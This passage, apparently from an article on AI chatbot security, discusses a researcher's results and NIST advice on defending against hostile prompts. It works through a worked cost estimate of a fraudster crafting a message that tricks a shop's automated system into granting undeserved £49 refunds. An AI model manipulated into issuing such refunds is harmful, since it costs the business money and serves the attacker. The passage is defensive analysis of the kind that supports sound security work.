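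Hard limits are useful despite the proof. Vassilev applies his results to systems that contain something an attacker could extract through prompts. If the database returns only Ann's orders, no prompt from Ann can extract Ben's address from it.

NIST recommends constant attacks by the defender's own testers, updates against each new hostile prompt, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev's aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford, and the shop can use this to roughly estimate how quickly it must close a hole. Suppose a fraudster spends £1,000 worth of effort to find a message that produces an undeserved £49 refund. With ten accounts and one automatic refund per account each month, he makes £490 a month and needs more than two months to break even. If the shop closes the hole within a month, he loses at least £510. This estimate holds only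 while he keeps the message to himself. If he posts it online, other people can use it at no cost, and only the daily cap on total refunds limits the shop's losses.
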